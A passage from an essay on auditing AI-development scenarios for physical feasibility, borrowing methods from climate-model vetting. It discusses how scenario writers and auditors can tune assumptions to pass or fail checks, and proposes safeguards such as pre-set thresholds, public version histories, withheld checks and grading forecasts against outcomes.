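Many of these researchers also build the models, but that hasn't made the checks lenient. IIASA, where Riahi works, develops the MESSAGE model, and only 8 of its 268 older scenarios in the collection passed the comparison with past data. Far fewer detailed scenarios exist for AI, so a small group from different institutions could probably audit all the prominent ones.

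Auditors make mistakes too. The IAM Consortium had to add an exception to its solar test because several older models reported much less capacity than their electricity output implied. Writers should therefore be able to respond to a draft audit, and the auditor should publish the response and any change to the verdict.

### Tuning a story to pass

If the criteria are published, writers can adjust a story until it passes. This often makes the story more realistic, as when a writer learns that a campus can't get 20 gigawatts and moves the chips to ten sites. It is a problem when a writer changes an assumption without new evidence, for example by raising the efficiency gain until the ratio falls to 0.99.

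A writer can also choose the most favourable value in every range. Each choice may be defensible, but the combination is very unlikely. If five independent numbers each have about a one-in-six chance of being at least 1.5 times better than the best estimate, the chance that all five are is about one in 10,000. Five such improvements together would reduce a ratio of 7 to less than 1. Riahi and colleagues similarly call it invalid to build an idealised scenario from the extremes of several benchmarks.

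Several rules would make it harder to tune a scenario's numbers so that it passes the check. Auditors should set their thresholds before reading the scenario and use their own central estimates instead of the writer's. Writers should keep every earlier version public and give a reason for each number they change. The audit should also state how many assumptions must be more favourable than the central estimate for the scenario to pass.

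The auditor can hold back a few checks until the text is final, then publish them with the rest. In the Northgate story, a writer who knew only about the power test might spread the chips over ten sites but forget the electricians needed to wire all ten in the same year. Any capacity estimate that shaped the story, as the limit on EUV machines shaped the forecast in Europe 2031, should count as an assumption, not a test.

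Auditors can also tune their figures, by choosing a low supply estimate to make a scenario fail. The best protection against tuning by either auditors or scenario writers is to grade their figures later against what happened. If an auditor's supply limits repeatedly turn out too low, readers can trust that auditor's next rejection less, just as they can trust a writer less if the quantities in their scenarios are repeatedly reached later than predicted.
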